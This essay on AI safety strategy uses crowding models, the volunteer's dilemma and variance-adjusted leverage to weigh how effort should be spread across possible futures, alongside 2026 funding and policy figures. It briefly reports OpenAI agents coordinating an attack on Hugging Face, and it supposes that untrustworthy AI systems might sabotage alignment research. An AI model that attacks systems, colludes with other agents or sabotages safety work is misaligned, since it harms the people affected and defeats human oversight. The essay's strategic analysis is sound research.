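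On this view, a slow takeoff can be crowded overall and still contain tasks that nobody is doing. If it attracts 200 times as much work but none goes to a particular problem, the planner shouldn't discount that problem at all for crowding. But to use this advice, researchers have to predict what other people will find obvious several years from now, and they may be as bad at predicting that as they are at predicting the technology.

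### Will others really do the work?

Anyone who relies on others assumes that they will act on the same problem, in time, with enough skill, and without being prompted.

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for tools that make products more useful but, as with the argument for default success, less plausible for precautions against failures that customers don't notice.

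Other people may also act too late. A safety method might take five successive stages of research, each lasting two years, while takeoff lasts only three years. However many people joined when takeoff began, they would complete only one stage before it ended, so the method would be ready in time only if others had already finished the first four. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the quantity of later work to outweigh this problem. They may be right about work that people can do in parallel.

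It is easier to check whether others are working on the same problem, because researchers publish much of what they do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people are using AI, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical or financial advice. The study found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so it may have missed some. Most of the gaps it identified concern everyday harms, not takeover. Still, counting all 1,178 papers as work on any one of these problems would greatly overstate the attention it gets.

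Planners can make the same mistake by counting research in neighbouring academic fields. A reader of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* doubted that most of the related research mattered much for alignment. The reader argued that it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected just because many academics study animals.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams categorized 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about tools for understanding a model's inner workings. None dealt mainly with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. The researchers then asked whether a better reputation, regulation or more useful products would give the companies reason to fill the gaps. They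 expected three areas to remain neglected: interactions between AI systems, new designs that are safe from the start, and deliberately created examples of misaligned AI for testing safety methods.

Two years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together to do it. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect this kind of failure. If known precautions would have been enough to prevent the attack, more research on interactions between AI systems might not have helped. The companies may also have done research that they didn't publish.

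The concentration of AI safety talent in one place is a bigger problem than its level of skill. *Have we already lost* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now employs more than half of the talent in AI safety, weighted by skill. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or its need for profit distorts its judgment, much of the field's best work could go wrong at once. Outside researchers may therefore be more valuable than you would expect from their numbers, even if they are less well equipped, and the difference in equipment may be small. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers think they have to join a company to work on the best models, but that some company employees have little more access than academics do.

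Finally, others may be doing the work only because someone is pressuring them. Suppose a company runs a costly safety test every year because an outside evaluator publishes the results. If the evaluator's funder sees the tests, decides that the company is already doing the work and withdraws the grant, the company may stop testing.

These doubts can greatly change an estimate of crowding. Suppose governments and companies announce that 1,000 people will work on safety, but they hire only 60% of them, a quarter of those hired work on the problem the planner cares about, and half of that group finish in time. The planner would then be joining 75 people. By the 1/E rule, and with the same chance of success, one more person adds about 13 times as much to a group of 75 as to a group of 1,000.

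### The volunteer's dilemma

Even people who are able and willing to do a task may leave it undone if each expects another to do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of N people can volunteer at a cost c. Everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c, if at least one person volunteers, and nothing otherwise.

The best arrangement is for one person to volunteer while the others wait, but without communication they can't settle who it should be. Game theorists therefore usually study the case in which everyone volunteers with the same probability, v. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour, if volunteering and waiting are equally good. Volunteering always yields b − c. Waiting yields b unless all N − 1 other people also wait, so:

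b − c = b(1 − (1 − v)^(N−1))

It follows that the chance of all the others waiting, (1 − v)^(N−1), equals c/b. The chance that nobody volunteers at all is (1 − v)^N, or:

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If volunteering costs a quarter of the benefit, the results are:

| People in the group | Chance that any one person volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
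| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, because each person becomes less willing to act, and this outweighs the larger number of possible volunteers. On average, each person gains b − c, the same as they would get for certain by volunteering.

Real groups do better than this. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reviews experiments in which larger groups almost always produced a volunteer, including one where every group of more than nine people did. Guha suggests that some people always volunteer because they assume nobody else will, and that a large enough group will contain at least one of them.

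Other people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told subjects that everyone in their group except one had received $10. A volunteer could give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that the unlucky person would end up with as much as the volunteer. Subjects could volunteer immediately, later or not at all, and only the first to volunteer would pay. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, and more did so when it cost less and when the experimenters publicly named those who paid. If 15% of people behave like this, a group of ten has a 20% chance of containing none of them, but a group of 50 has less than a 0.1% chance.

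Some AI safety tasks resemble the game. Checking a company's safety assessment, for example, might take only one competent organisation, but every organisation that could do it might assume that another will. The experiments suggest that a large field is less likely to leave such a task undone, at least if people enjoy the task or get credit for it. Dull or unpopular tasks may be closer to Diekmann's equilibrium.

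The analogy with the volunteer's dilemma does not fit most research, which needs many contributors, any of whom may fail. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that eager volunteers solve the problem "unless widespread participation is needed", and preventing takeover may well need it. AI safety organisations are also unequal, because a leading company can test its own models far more easily than an outsider can. And unlike Diekmann's players, they can talk to each other. Diekmann found that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. AI safety organisations could do this by telling each other which tasks they have taken on and which they have dropped.

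### Finding work that others won't do

A planner can guard against this mutual deference by listing the necessary tasks and who is doing each. If nobody can name the organisation responsible for a task, it may not be crowded, however large the field is. Michael Dickens did something similar for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviewing 34 areas of AI safety and identifying 77 organisations working in them. One of the main findings was that few people were working on policy advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies implemented. A task that nobody is doing isn't always an opportunity, since people may have avoided it because it can't be done.

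Promises need separate treatment from work in progress. Suppose 100 people work on a problem and there is a 50% chance that a government will keep its promise to add 900 more. If leverage is inversely proportional to the number of people working, the correct average is ½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/1,000, or 0.0055. This is about three times the figure a planner would get by using the expected total of 550 people, and more than five times the figure from assuming that the government will keep its promise.

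80,000 Hours advises job applicants to ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the applicant. Before funding work that a company or government might do itself, a foundation can likewise ask that organisation what it would do if the foundation didn't fund the work. An organisation that wants a grant has reason to say it would do nothing without one, so it is useful to check the answer against past budgets and hiring plans.

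A planner can also look for small projects that make a large field's work more effective. In the response curve, the log-odds of success rise with β ln E, so making everyone's work 1% more effective is worth as much as adding 1% more people. That is ten people in a field of 1,000 and 1,000 people in a field of 100,000. Crowding therefore reduces the value of adding one person, but not the value of a given percentage improvement in everyone else's work. Such an improvement might come from a better test that every company adopts, or from evidence that a popular method doesn't work. Large organisations can be hard to influence, so the planner still has to estimate the chance that they will adopt the improvement.

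### When crowding justifies doing less

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for a team that would use human feedback to make current chatbots less offensive. Companies already do a lot of this work, which protects their reputations and uses the same training that makes their products more helpful. They also have the models and the users' data. If they would continue at the same pace without the grant, the team would mostly repeat or replace their work, and the foundation should spend its money elsewhere, even if chatbots are still sometimes offensive.

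But the foundation shouldn't extend that judgment to everything called human feedback. Delaney and colleagues thought that debate and similar methods for supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily evaluate were too undeveloped in 2024 to do much for a company's reputation. The foundation would need to find out who is working on those methods now before treating them as crowded.

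## How much governments and companies are doing about AI risk

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 did policy and other non-technical work. These counts are rough, and revisions have usually raised them. They can miss company engineers who work on safety only some of the time, but they include everyone at organisations that also study other questions about AI, such as its ethics.

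Many more people are trying to join. Between 2,000 and 2,500 should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, though there may not be jobs for most of them. If a fifth went on to do technical research full-time, they would add 400 to 500 people to the 600. If the chance of success stayed the same, then by the 1/E rule a newcomer would add a little over half as much as one did in 2025.

Headcounts don't show which problems people work on. Budgets give a better idea, as long as the planner separates current spending from pledges.

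### Government money

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing power. The money is an operating budget, so a planner can treat it as real effort.

The institute also gives grants. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, one programme offers £5 million for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems, in grants of up to £200,000. A second programme, the Alignment Project, is more relevant to AI takeover. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts its total funding at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That total is made up of pledges and isn't an annual budget.

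Britain spends more on AI for other purposes. Its main public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to the AI sector over four years, according to the UK government. That is £400 million a year, about six times the institute's budget.

U.S. federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, describes as an effort to use AI to speed up research in 278 projects. This should not be counted as safety spending. The British institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024.

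A newer American body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it commissioned an assessment of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. Both could be useful, but neither has produced results so far.

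The European Union relies more on law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025, supervises the developers.

### Company and charitable money

Companies say much less about what they spend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but he didn't say how large it was.

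Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and security, and is now moving over 100 more to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The second group alone is about a sixth of the number of people who did technical safety research in 2025. Not all of them will work on alignment, so a planner interested in alignment should count only those who do.

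Some charitable spending on AI has little to do with catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts or local journalism and are exploring how AI could help them. A planner who used total "AI philanthropy" to measure spending on catastrophic risk would include these grants and overestimate it.

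Other grants have funded work that bears directly on takeover. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood supplied one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects much more money to follow. He projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares.

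That figure covers charity of every kind, but a small part of it would more than double spending on AI safety. Assuming each of the field's 1,100 people cost $300,000 a year, the whole field cost about $330 million in 2025. One percent of Berger's projection would be $400 million.

Anthropic has since listed its shares, but the money could still disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that some of the largest existing funders also have much of their wealth in AI, so existing and new funding might shrink together.

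Another person who answered Chen thought this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had crashed. That is plausible if a crash delays dangerous AI for a long time. But organisations would be laying off researchers just as they gained more time to use them, and work that has to be done in many stages would suffer most. In any case, a planner shouldn't use one estimate of crowding for every future, because there will probably be far more safety money in futures where AI companies thrive than in ones where they fail.

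### Compared with spending on capabilities

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376.1 billion on capital investments in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which takes the figures from company filings. The estimated $330 million for the safety field is about 0.09% of the 2025 figure. Even if the count of safety workers missed nine out of ten, the share would be under 1%.

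The comparison is loose because the filings don't separate AI from other data centres, and the safety estimate leaves out most of the computing power that safety researchers use. But no reasonable correction would bring the two sums close together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it will pay over several years.

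The imbalance shows that the companies could afford to do more about safety, but not that any particular safety problem is neglected. Spending on data centres can change the chance of solving a problem, for instance by leaving less time, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work already being done on it.

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a paragraph in which the chief executive says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months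 apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, think Anthropic's delay of a large training run will barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, so it can keep finding improvements while the training run waits. Rojas notes that Amodei expected this research to make up for some of the delay, "but far from all". In the forecasters' model, it makes up for about 94%.

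Anthropic's second promise is that, as an experiment, it won't use a newly trained frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the model's first 14 days. This promise got less attention than the first and may matter more. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would put off superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's. All the figures assume the wait continues throughout takeoff.

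| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The longer wait would still be much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation, because they used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model. If that model is wrong about how much research depends on having the newest AI, both sets of figures are wrong.

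None of these estimates includes what Anthropic does with the time. More than 100 extra people working on security and monitoring could make the next model safer even if it arrived on the same day. A planner should therefore count the transfers as extra effort and not assume the world has gained six weeks.

One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was about to spend a few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Outside evaluators working inside the company might be able to settle the question.

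Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, but it then did, slightly. OpenAI has also temporarily stopped training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to stop.

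### Promises that came to less

OpenAI did not keep its best-known promise to alignment researchers. In July 2023 it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to align superintelligent AI. Within a year its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A foundation that turned down alignment researchers in 2023 because it thought OpenAI was handling the problem would have relied on work that mostly didn't happen.

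Diplomacy is harder to assess. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries discussed AI guardrails again in November but published no details. A hotline could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down or test anything, so a planner has no reason yet to count the talks as work on those problems.

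### Tasks that outsiders did take over

Governments have also acted on AI risk. In mid-2026 the Trump administration began to decide which advanced models companies could release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

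These restrictions were binding and took effect quickly, unlike most voluntary commitments. But the administration imposed them with few rules and little transparency, so it is hard to predict whether it would do the same next time. The restrictions also concerned access to models, and stopping a public release does not reduce the danger from agents that a company is testing internally, such as the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

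Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. If other companies follow, outsiders will be able to check whether delays and safeguards are real. The accord doesn't legally require such access, however, and Amodei is now asking for legislation that would.

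Politics changed fastest. Dickens's review of the field had found few people working on policy advocacy. Leading the Future, a campaign group that set out to discourage AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin report that by October 2026 it had gone a quarter without a new donation, and that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the midterm elections. Someone who still relied on Dickens's finding to choose a career or a grant could badly overestimate how neglected election spending is. However, campaign donations don't show that anyone is drafting workable laws.

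### Which problems are covered

The problems that get the most attention are those that several well-funded organisations have their own reasons to keep working on. Companies already train current models to follow instructions and avoid offending customers. Organisations also test whether new models would be useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The British institute pays staff to do such testing, the American government has held back models over their capabilities, and Rojas reports that Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These tests may not be good enough, but another small team running similar ones would mostly repeat what others do. It would probably achieve more by finding something the tests miss.

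Existing work covers part of what is needed for security, monitoring and outside scrutiny of the AI that companies use internally. Anthropic's decision to delay training shows that it wanted better security than it had, and its staff transfers are a serious attempt to improve it. But much of this work depends on what one or two companies choose to do. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk assessment are another reason not to treat these problems as solved.

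Some work is also being done on aligning systems more capable than people, though nobody has solved the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned with that accusation, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hundreds of people do technical safety research, and the Alignment Project is paying for more, so the lack of a plan is better evidence that the problem is hard, or that people are working on the wrong parts of it, than that it is neglected.

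Hardly anyone has developed reliable ways to slow AI across companies and countries. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. These employees are well placed to know. They published the statement in July, before the hotline and Anthropic's delay, but neither of those supplies the missing tools. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. If that is right, a waiting period in American law would not be enough.

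Companies may also be doing very little about failures that arise when many AI systems interact, as Delaney and colleagues expected. Their evidence ends in July 2024, and the Hugging Face attack has given companies a strong reason to start work on such failures, so a planner should check for newer work before assuming the gap remains.

These neglected problems may lack founders more than money. Coefficient Giving, which has plenty of money to give, is looking for people to start new AI safety organisations, and its *Project Tailwind* page refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder that wants applicants has reason to stress the gaps, but if it has to advertise for founders, someone able to start an organisation may add more than another donor would.

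## When more than one reason applies, and how to divide effort

Planners sometimes believe that a future is either safe or hopeless but don't know which. They might give it even odds of success because they think alignment will be either so easy that ordinary training achieves it or so hard that nobody manages it in time. Extra work would add little in either case, even though a 50% estimate seems to put the future where extra work would help most.

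Forethought illustrates this with a campaign for a bill in a city council. If the members are undecided and the odds are about even, lobbying them could well change the result. But suppose the mayor has taken a firm position that most members will follow, and the campaigner doesn't know what it is. The odds are still about even from the campaigner's point of view, but lobbying is much less likely to change the result.

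### Subtracting the variance

In the logistic model, a unit of effort adds αp(1−p) to the chance of success. A planner who is unsure of p needs the average of p(1−p) over all the values p might have. It isn't enough to work out the average value, p̄, and put that into the formula. Variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average, so:

average of p(1−p) = p̄ − (p̄² + Var(p)) = p̄(1−p̄) − Var(p)

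Moorhouse and Attubato, writing for Forethought, derived that if α doesn't depend on p, expected leverage is proportional to p̄(1−p̄) minus the variance of p. Variance is never negative, so for a given average, uncertainty about p lowers the value of extra work. If the planner is certain that p is either 0 or 1, the variance equals p̄(1−p̄) and the value falls to zero.

The table compares five planners who all put the average chance of success at 50%.

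| What the planner believes about p | Variance | Average of p(1−p) | Compared with certain even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Every value is equally likely | 0.083 | 0.167 | 67% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 45% chance that it is 1%, 45% that it is 99%, 10% that it is 50% | 0.216 | 0.034 | 14% |
| Even chances that it is 1% or 99% | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | 4% |

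The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice in statistics for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability p. Its graph is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. Forethought prefers it to treating every value of p as equally likely, because that would make a p between 45% and 55% a thousand times as probable as a p below one in 10,000, which is a strong assumption to make with so little knowledge. Under the Jeffreys prior, the middle range is only ten times as probable.

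The Jeffreys prior only halves the value of extra work, even though it looks extreme. It still gives a 59% chance that p lies between 10% and 90%, and that range provides about 90% of the expected value. In the fourth row, the planner is nearly sure that the future is either safe or doomed but keeps a 10% credence that it could go either way. That 10% provides about three-quarters of the value and makes the work more than three times as valuable as in the last row. So before giving up on a future because "alignment is either easy or impossible", a planner should ask how confidently they can rule out everything in between, since few arguments about AI are good enough to do so with 99% confidence.

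Forethought used the formula to estimate the value of work on "flourishing", which means reaching a mostly great future if humanity survives. Moorhouse and Attubato guessed that the chance of flourishing is probably close to zero, but gave about 10% credence to it being between 10% and 95%, and a little to it being near 100%. This uncertainty lowers the expected gain from extra work by about 60%, compared with a case where the chance is known to equal its average. They guessed that the reduction for work on survival would be smaller, because people have more evidence about survival. For example, nuclear near misses are evidence that survival isn't guaranteed. After both corrections, work on survival looked about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it had before.

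Moorhouse and Attubato were struck by how small such penalties are, even when a planner believes the outcome is almost entirely predetermined. They wrote that a factor of two feels like "small change" when so much else is unknown. That is fair for the Jeffreys prior and their own estimate, but the even split between 1% and 99% lowers the value by a factor of 25, which is enough to change most decisions.

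The formula is also accurate only for small projects. A large programme that added 2 to the log-odds of success would raise the chance of success by 38 percentage points if p were known to be 50%, but by an average of 3.4 points if p were equally likely to be 1% or 99%, so the penalty would be a factor of 11.

### Finding out which it is

A planner who can't tell whether a future is safe or doomed could fund research to find out. If p is either 1% or 99%, the answer won't make alignment work in that future any more attractive, because the slope is 0.0099 either way. But it could change other decisions. The planner might campaign for a delay if p turned out to be 1%, or turn to the problems that alignment doesn't solve if it was 99%.

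The research is more useful to the planner in the fourth row of the table. It has a 10% chance of showing that the future is at even odds, where work is worth more than seven times the planner's current estimate. If the future isn't at even odds, the planner can spend the money elsewhere. Moorhouse and Attubato recommend that planners favour problems whose difficulty they know, all else equal, and a study can make an unknown problem one of these by revealing its difficulty.

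### Two separate reasons for pessimism

In some futures, AI takeover might be hard to avoid, and the world might turn out badly even if people avoided it. Forethought suggests that people working on one of these problems act as if they are optimistic about the other, because their work is worth most in futures where the other turns out well.

Suppose two projects would each reduce the risk of takeover, but in different, equally likely futures. The first lowers the risk by two percentage points in a future where the world after avoiding takeover would be worth 10 on a scale of 100. The second lowers it by one point in a future where that world would be worth 50. The first project gains 0.2 units and the second gains 0.5, so the second is two and a half times as valuable even though it reduces takeover risk by less.

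### Counting crowding twice

Suppose the foundation from the earlier example asks its advisers what one more research team would add in the crowded future, and they say 0.02 percentage points. To reach that figure, the advisers had to account for everyone else's work, including discoveries others would soon make anyway. If the foundation then divides the figure by the size of the field, it counts the effect of crowding twice.

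The crowded future was going to get 12% of the money. If ten times as many people work on it as on each of the other two futures, and the foundation divides that future's figure by ten to account for this, its share drops to about 1%.

Dividing by total effort is right when the advisers estimate the effect of a percentage increase. If they say that 10% more work would raise the chance of success by two percentage points, and 1,000 people work in the field, then 100 more people would add two points and one more person would add 0.02 points. Forethought makes the same distinction when it says that its measure, the gain per unit of effort, "bakes in neglectedness". A planner who is unsure which kind of estimate they have can check whether it would change if half the field left and the chance of success stayed the same. If so, the estimate already includes crowding.

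A direct estimate of impact is usually better evidence than a count of the people working on a problem. *Against neglectedness* argues that a planner learns much less from a problem's neglectedness than from even a shallow look at the problem. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds that neglectedness is even less informative when other funders share the planner's values. Those funders will already have chosen the best opportunities they could find, so a problem they have left alone is more likely to be a poor opportunity. In the extreme case, neglectedness and marginal impact are uncorrelated.

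Planners can also underestimate crowding. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the example of "improving institutional decision-making". Many people help to make institutions saner without using that phrase to describe their jobs. A planner can easily overstate neglectedness by counting only the people who use the phrase, while measuring importance by how much better the world would be if its key institutions were saner. In AI safety, a planner would make the same mistake by crediting a project with the whole value of preventing takeover while counting only the people who use one particular method.

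The guide also shows how combining a hopeless problem with a tractable one can make the tractable one look better than it is. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then expands its goal to include 100,000 people in a war zone whom it can't reach. The goal is now about 1,000 times as important and still very neglected. A planner who assumes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will conclude that donations to the charity now do at least ten times as much good, although the money will still go to vaccinating the same 100 people. The same mistake can happen by accident in AI safety, where many goals are very broad, such as "prepare for superintelligence". Planners should count only the part of the problem that the work can reach.

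### When other people's work makes yours more useful

The crowding argument assumes that other people are doing the same job. Suppose success requires both that researchers find a safety method and that companies adopt it. If the chance of adoption is 2%, a project that makes finding the method one percentage point more likely adds only 0.02 points to the chance of success. If a government then raises the chance of adoption to 50%, the same project adds 0.5 points, 25 times as much, even though more people are now working on the problem.

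A planner who saw only that the government had become involved might have left the field just as work there became worthwhile. To avoid this, the planner needs to know whether newcomers are doing the planner's task or a different one that success also depends on.

When a future seems to leave too little time for a line of research, AI systems might do the remaining work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even hopelessly incomplete research can be useful, because people can ask AI systems to continue it once those systems can do research. Without that earlier work, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. The argument is weaker if the first such systems are untrustworthy, since they might sabotage the work, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a ten-year research plan just because powerful AI may arrive in three years.

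The chance of success can depend heavily on what others do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate closely and at 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. In the second case, Greenblatt recommends concentrating on building political will, which means getting other people to act. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to the situations in between, where a leading company, or a small team inside one, does what it can.

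### If everyone works on even odds

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied to Shlegeris that worlds at even odds aren't always the best target. If the 50% worlds already have all the researchers and the 90% worlds have none, a newcomer should probably choose the 90% worlds. (They were discussing the chance of doom, but the argument is the same for a 90% chance of success, because p(1−p) is 0.09 in both cases.)

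Steinhardt also thought the problem might be more tractable where the chance of doom is 10% than where it is 50%. In the logistic model, this would mean α is higher in the safer world. α would need to be about 2.8 times as high there to make up for the flatter slope.

The version of the curve that includes crowding can show how far his main objection goes. One more person adds βp(1−p)/E to the chance of success in a future, where E is the number of people already working on it. A field can't improve its overall chances by moving someone from one future to another once the last person adds the same amount everywhere, after weighting by credence. If the stakes and β are the same in every future, each person's work helps in only one, and p stays fixed, this happens when each future's share of the people is proportional to:

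credence × p(1−p)

A hypothetical field is preparing for three futures. In the gradual one, AI develops slowly and the chance of success is 90%. In the hurried one, companies have less time but take some care, and the chance is 50%. In the reckless one, they race ahead, and the chance is 1%.

| Future | Credence | Chance of success | Credence × p(1−p) | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 60% | 90% | 0.054 | 51% |
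| Hurried | 20% | 50% | 0.050 | 47% |
| Reckless | 20% | 1% | 0.002 | 2% |

If p(1−p) were the same in all three futures, their shares of effort would match their credences. The hurried future gets more than twice its credence because it is at even odds, but the gradual future still gets slightly more effort than the hurried one because it is three times as likely.

Suppose too many people have followed the advice about even odds. Of 1,000 people, 750 are working on the hurried future, 200 on the gradual one and 50 on the reckless one. A newcomer would then add about four times as much by joining the 200 as by joining the 750. The gradual future would remain the better choice until about 8% more people were working on it than on the hurried one.

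The shares describe how the whole field should divide its effort. A foundation that provides 2% of the field's money shouldn't divide its own budget the same way. It should give to whichever future has the least effort relative to its proper share, which in this example is the gradual one. If every funder copied the percentages without checking what the others were doing, the field would correct its imbalance much more slowly.

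E should include the work that people will do before the future arrives, as well as the work they are doing now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that planners should prefer risks that might come early, all else equal, partly because more people will work on the later ones. How broadly the planner defines the work also matters. Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023) point out in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that a popular problem may have solutions that hardly anyone is trying. A planner considering one of those should estimate its effect directly and not use the headcount for the whole future.

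### How the shares change with the estimates

The table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the others as they were. The shares are rounded.

| Change | Gradual | Hurried | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 47% | 2% |
| Gradual: 80% chance of success | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| Gradual: 99% | 10% | 86% | 3% |
| Hurried: 40% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Hurried: even chances that it is 1% or 99% | 93% | 3% | 3% |
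| Reckless: 10% | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| Reckless: 0.1% | 52% | 48% | 0.2% |

As in the earlier examples, errors in estimating the chance of success matter most when that chance is near 0% or 100%. Raising the estimate for the gradual future from 90% to 99% shifts two-fifths of the field's effort, and raising the estimate for the reckless future from 1% to 10% multiplies that future's share of effort by nearly eight.

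The largest change comes from the variance formula. If the 50% for the hurried future is an even split between nearly safe and nearly doomed, its share falls from 47% to 3%, even though the estimated chance of success stays the same. A planner who asks experts for a single probability would miss this, so it would be better to ask how likely they think p is to be below 5% or above 95%.

The second change in the table bears on an argument that *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes. A safety researcher was fairly sure that alignment would succeed by default, but others kept telling him to carry on for the sake of the remaining 1%. The essay objects that people should notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important", and that the field should spread its effort across possible worlds. On the logistic curve, the value of extra work falls by a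 factor of 25 when the chance of success rises from 50% to 99%. In the example, a gradual future with a 99% chance of success needs about 100 of the 1,000 people instead of 510. Most of those 510 could therefore leave with a clear conscience, but it would be a mistake for all of them to leave.

### Where the simple division goes wrong

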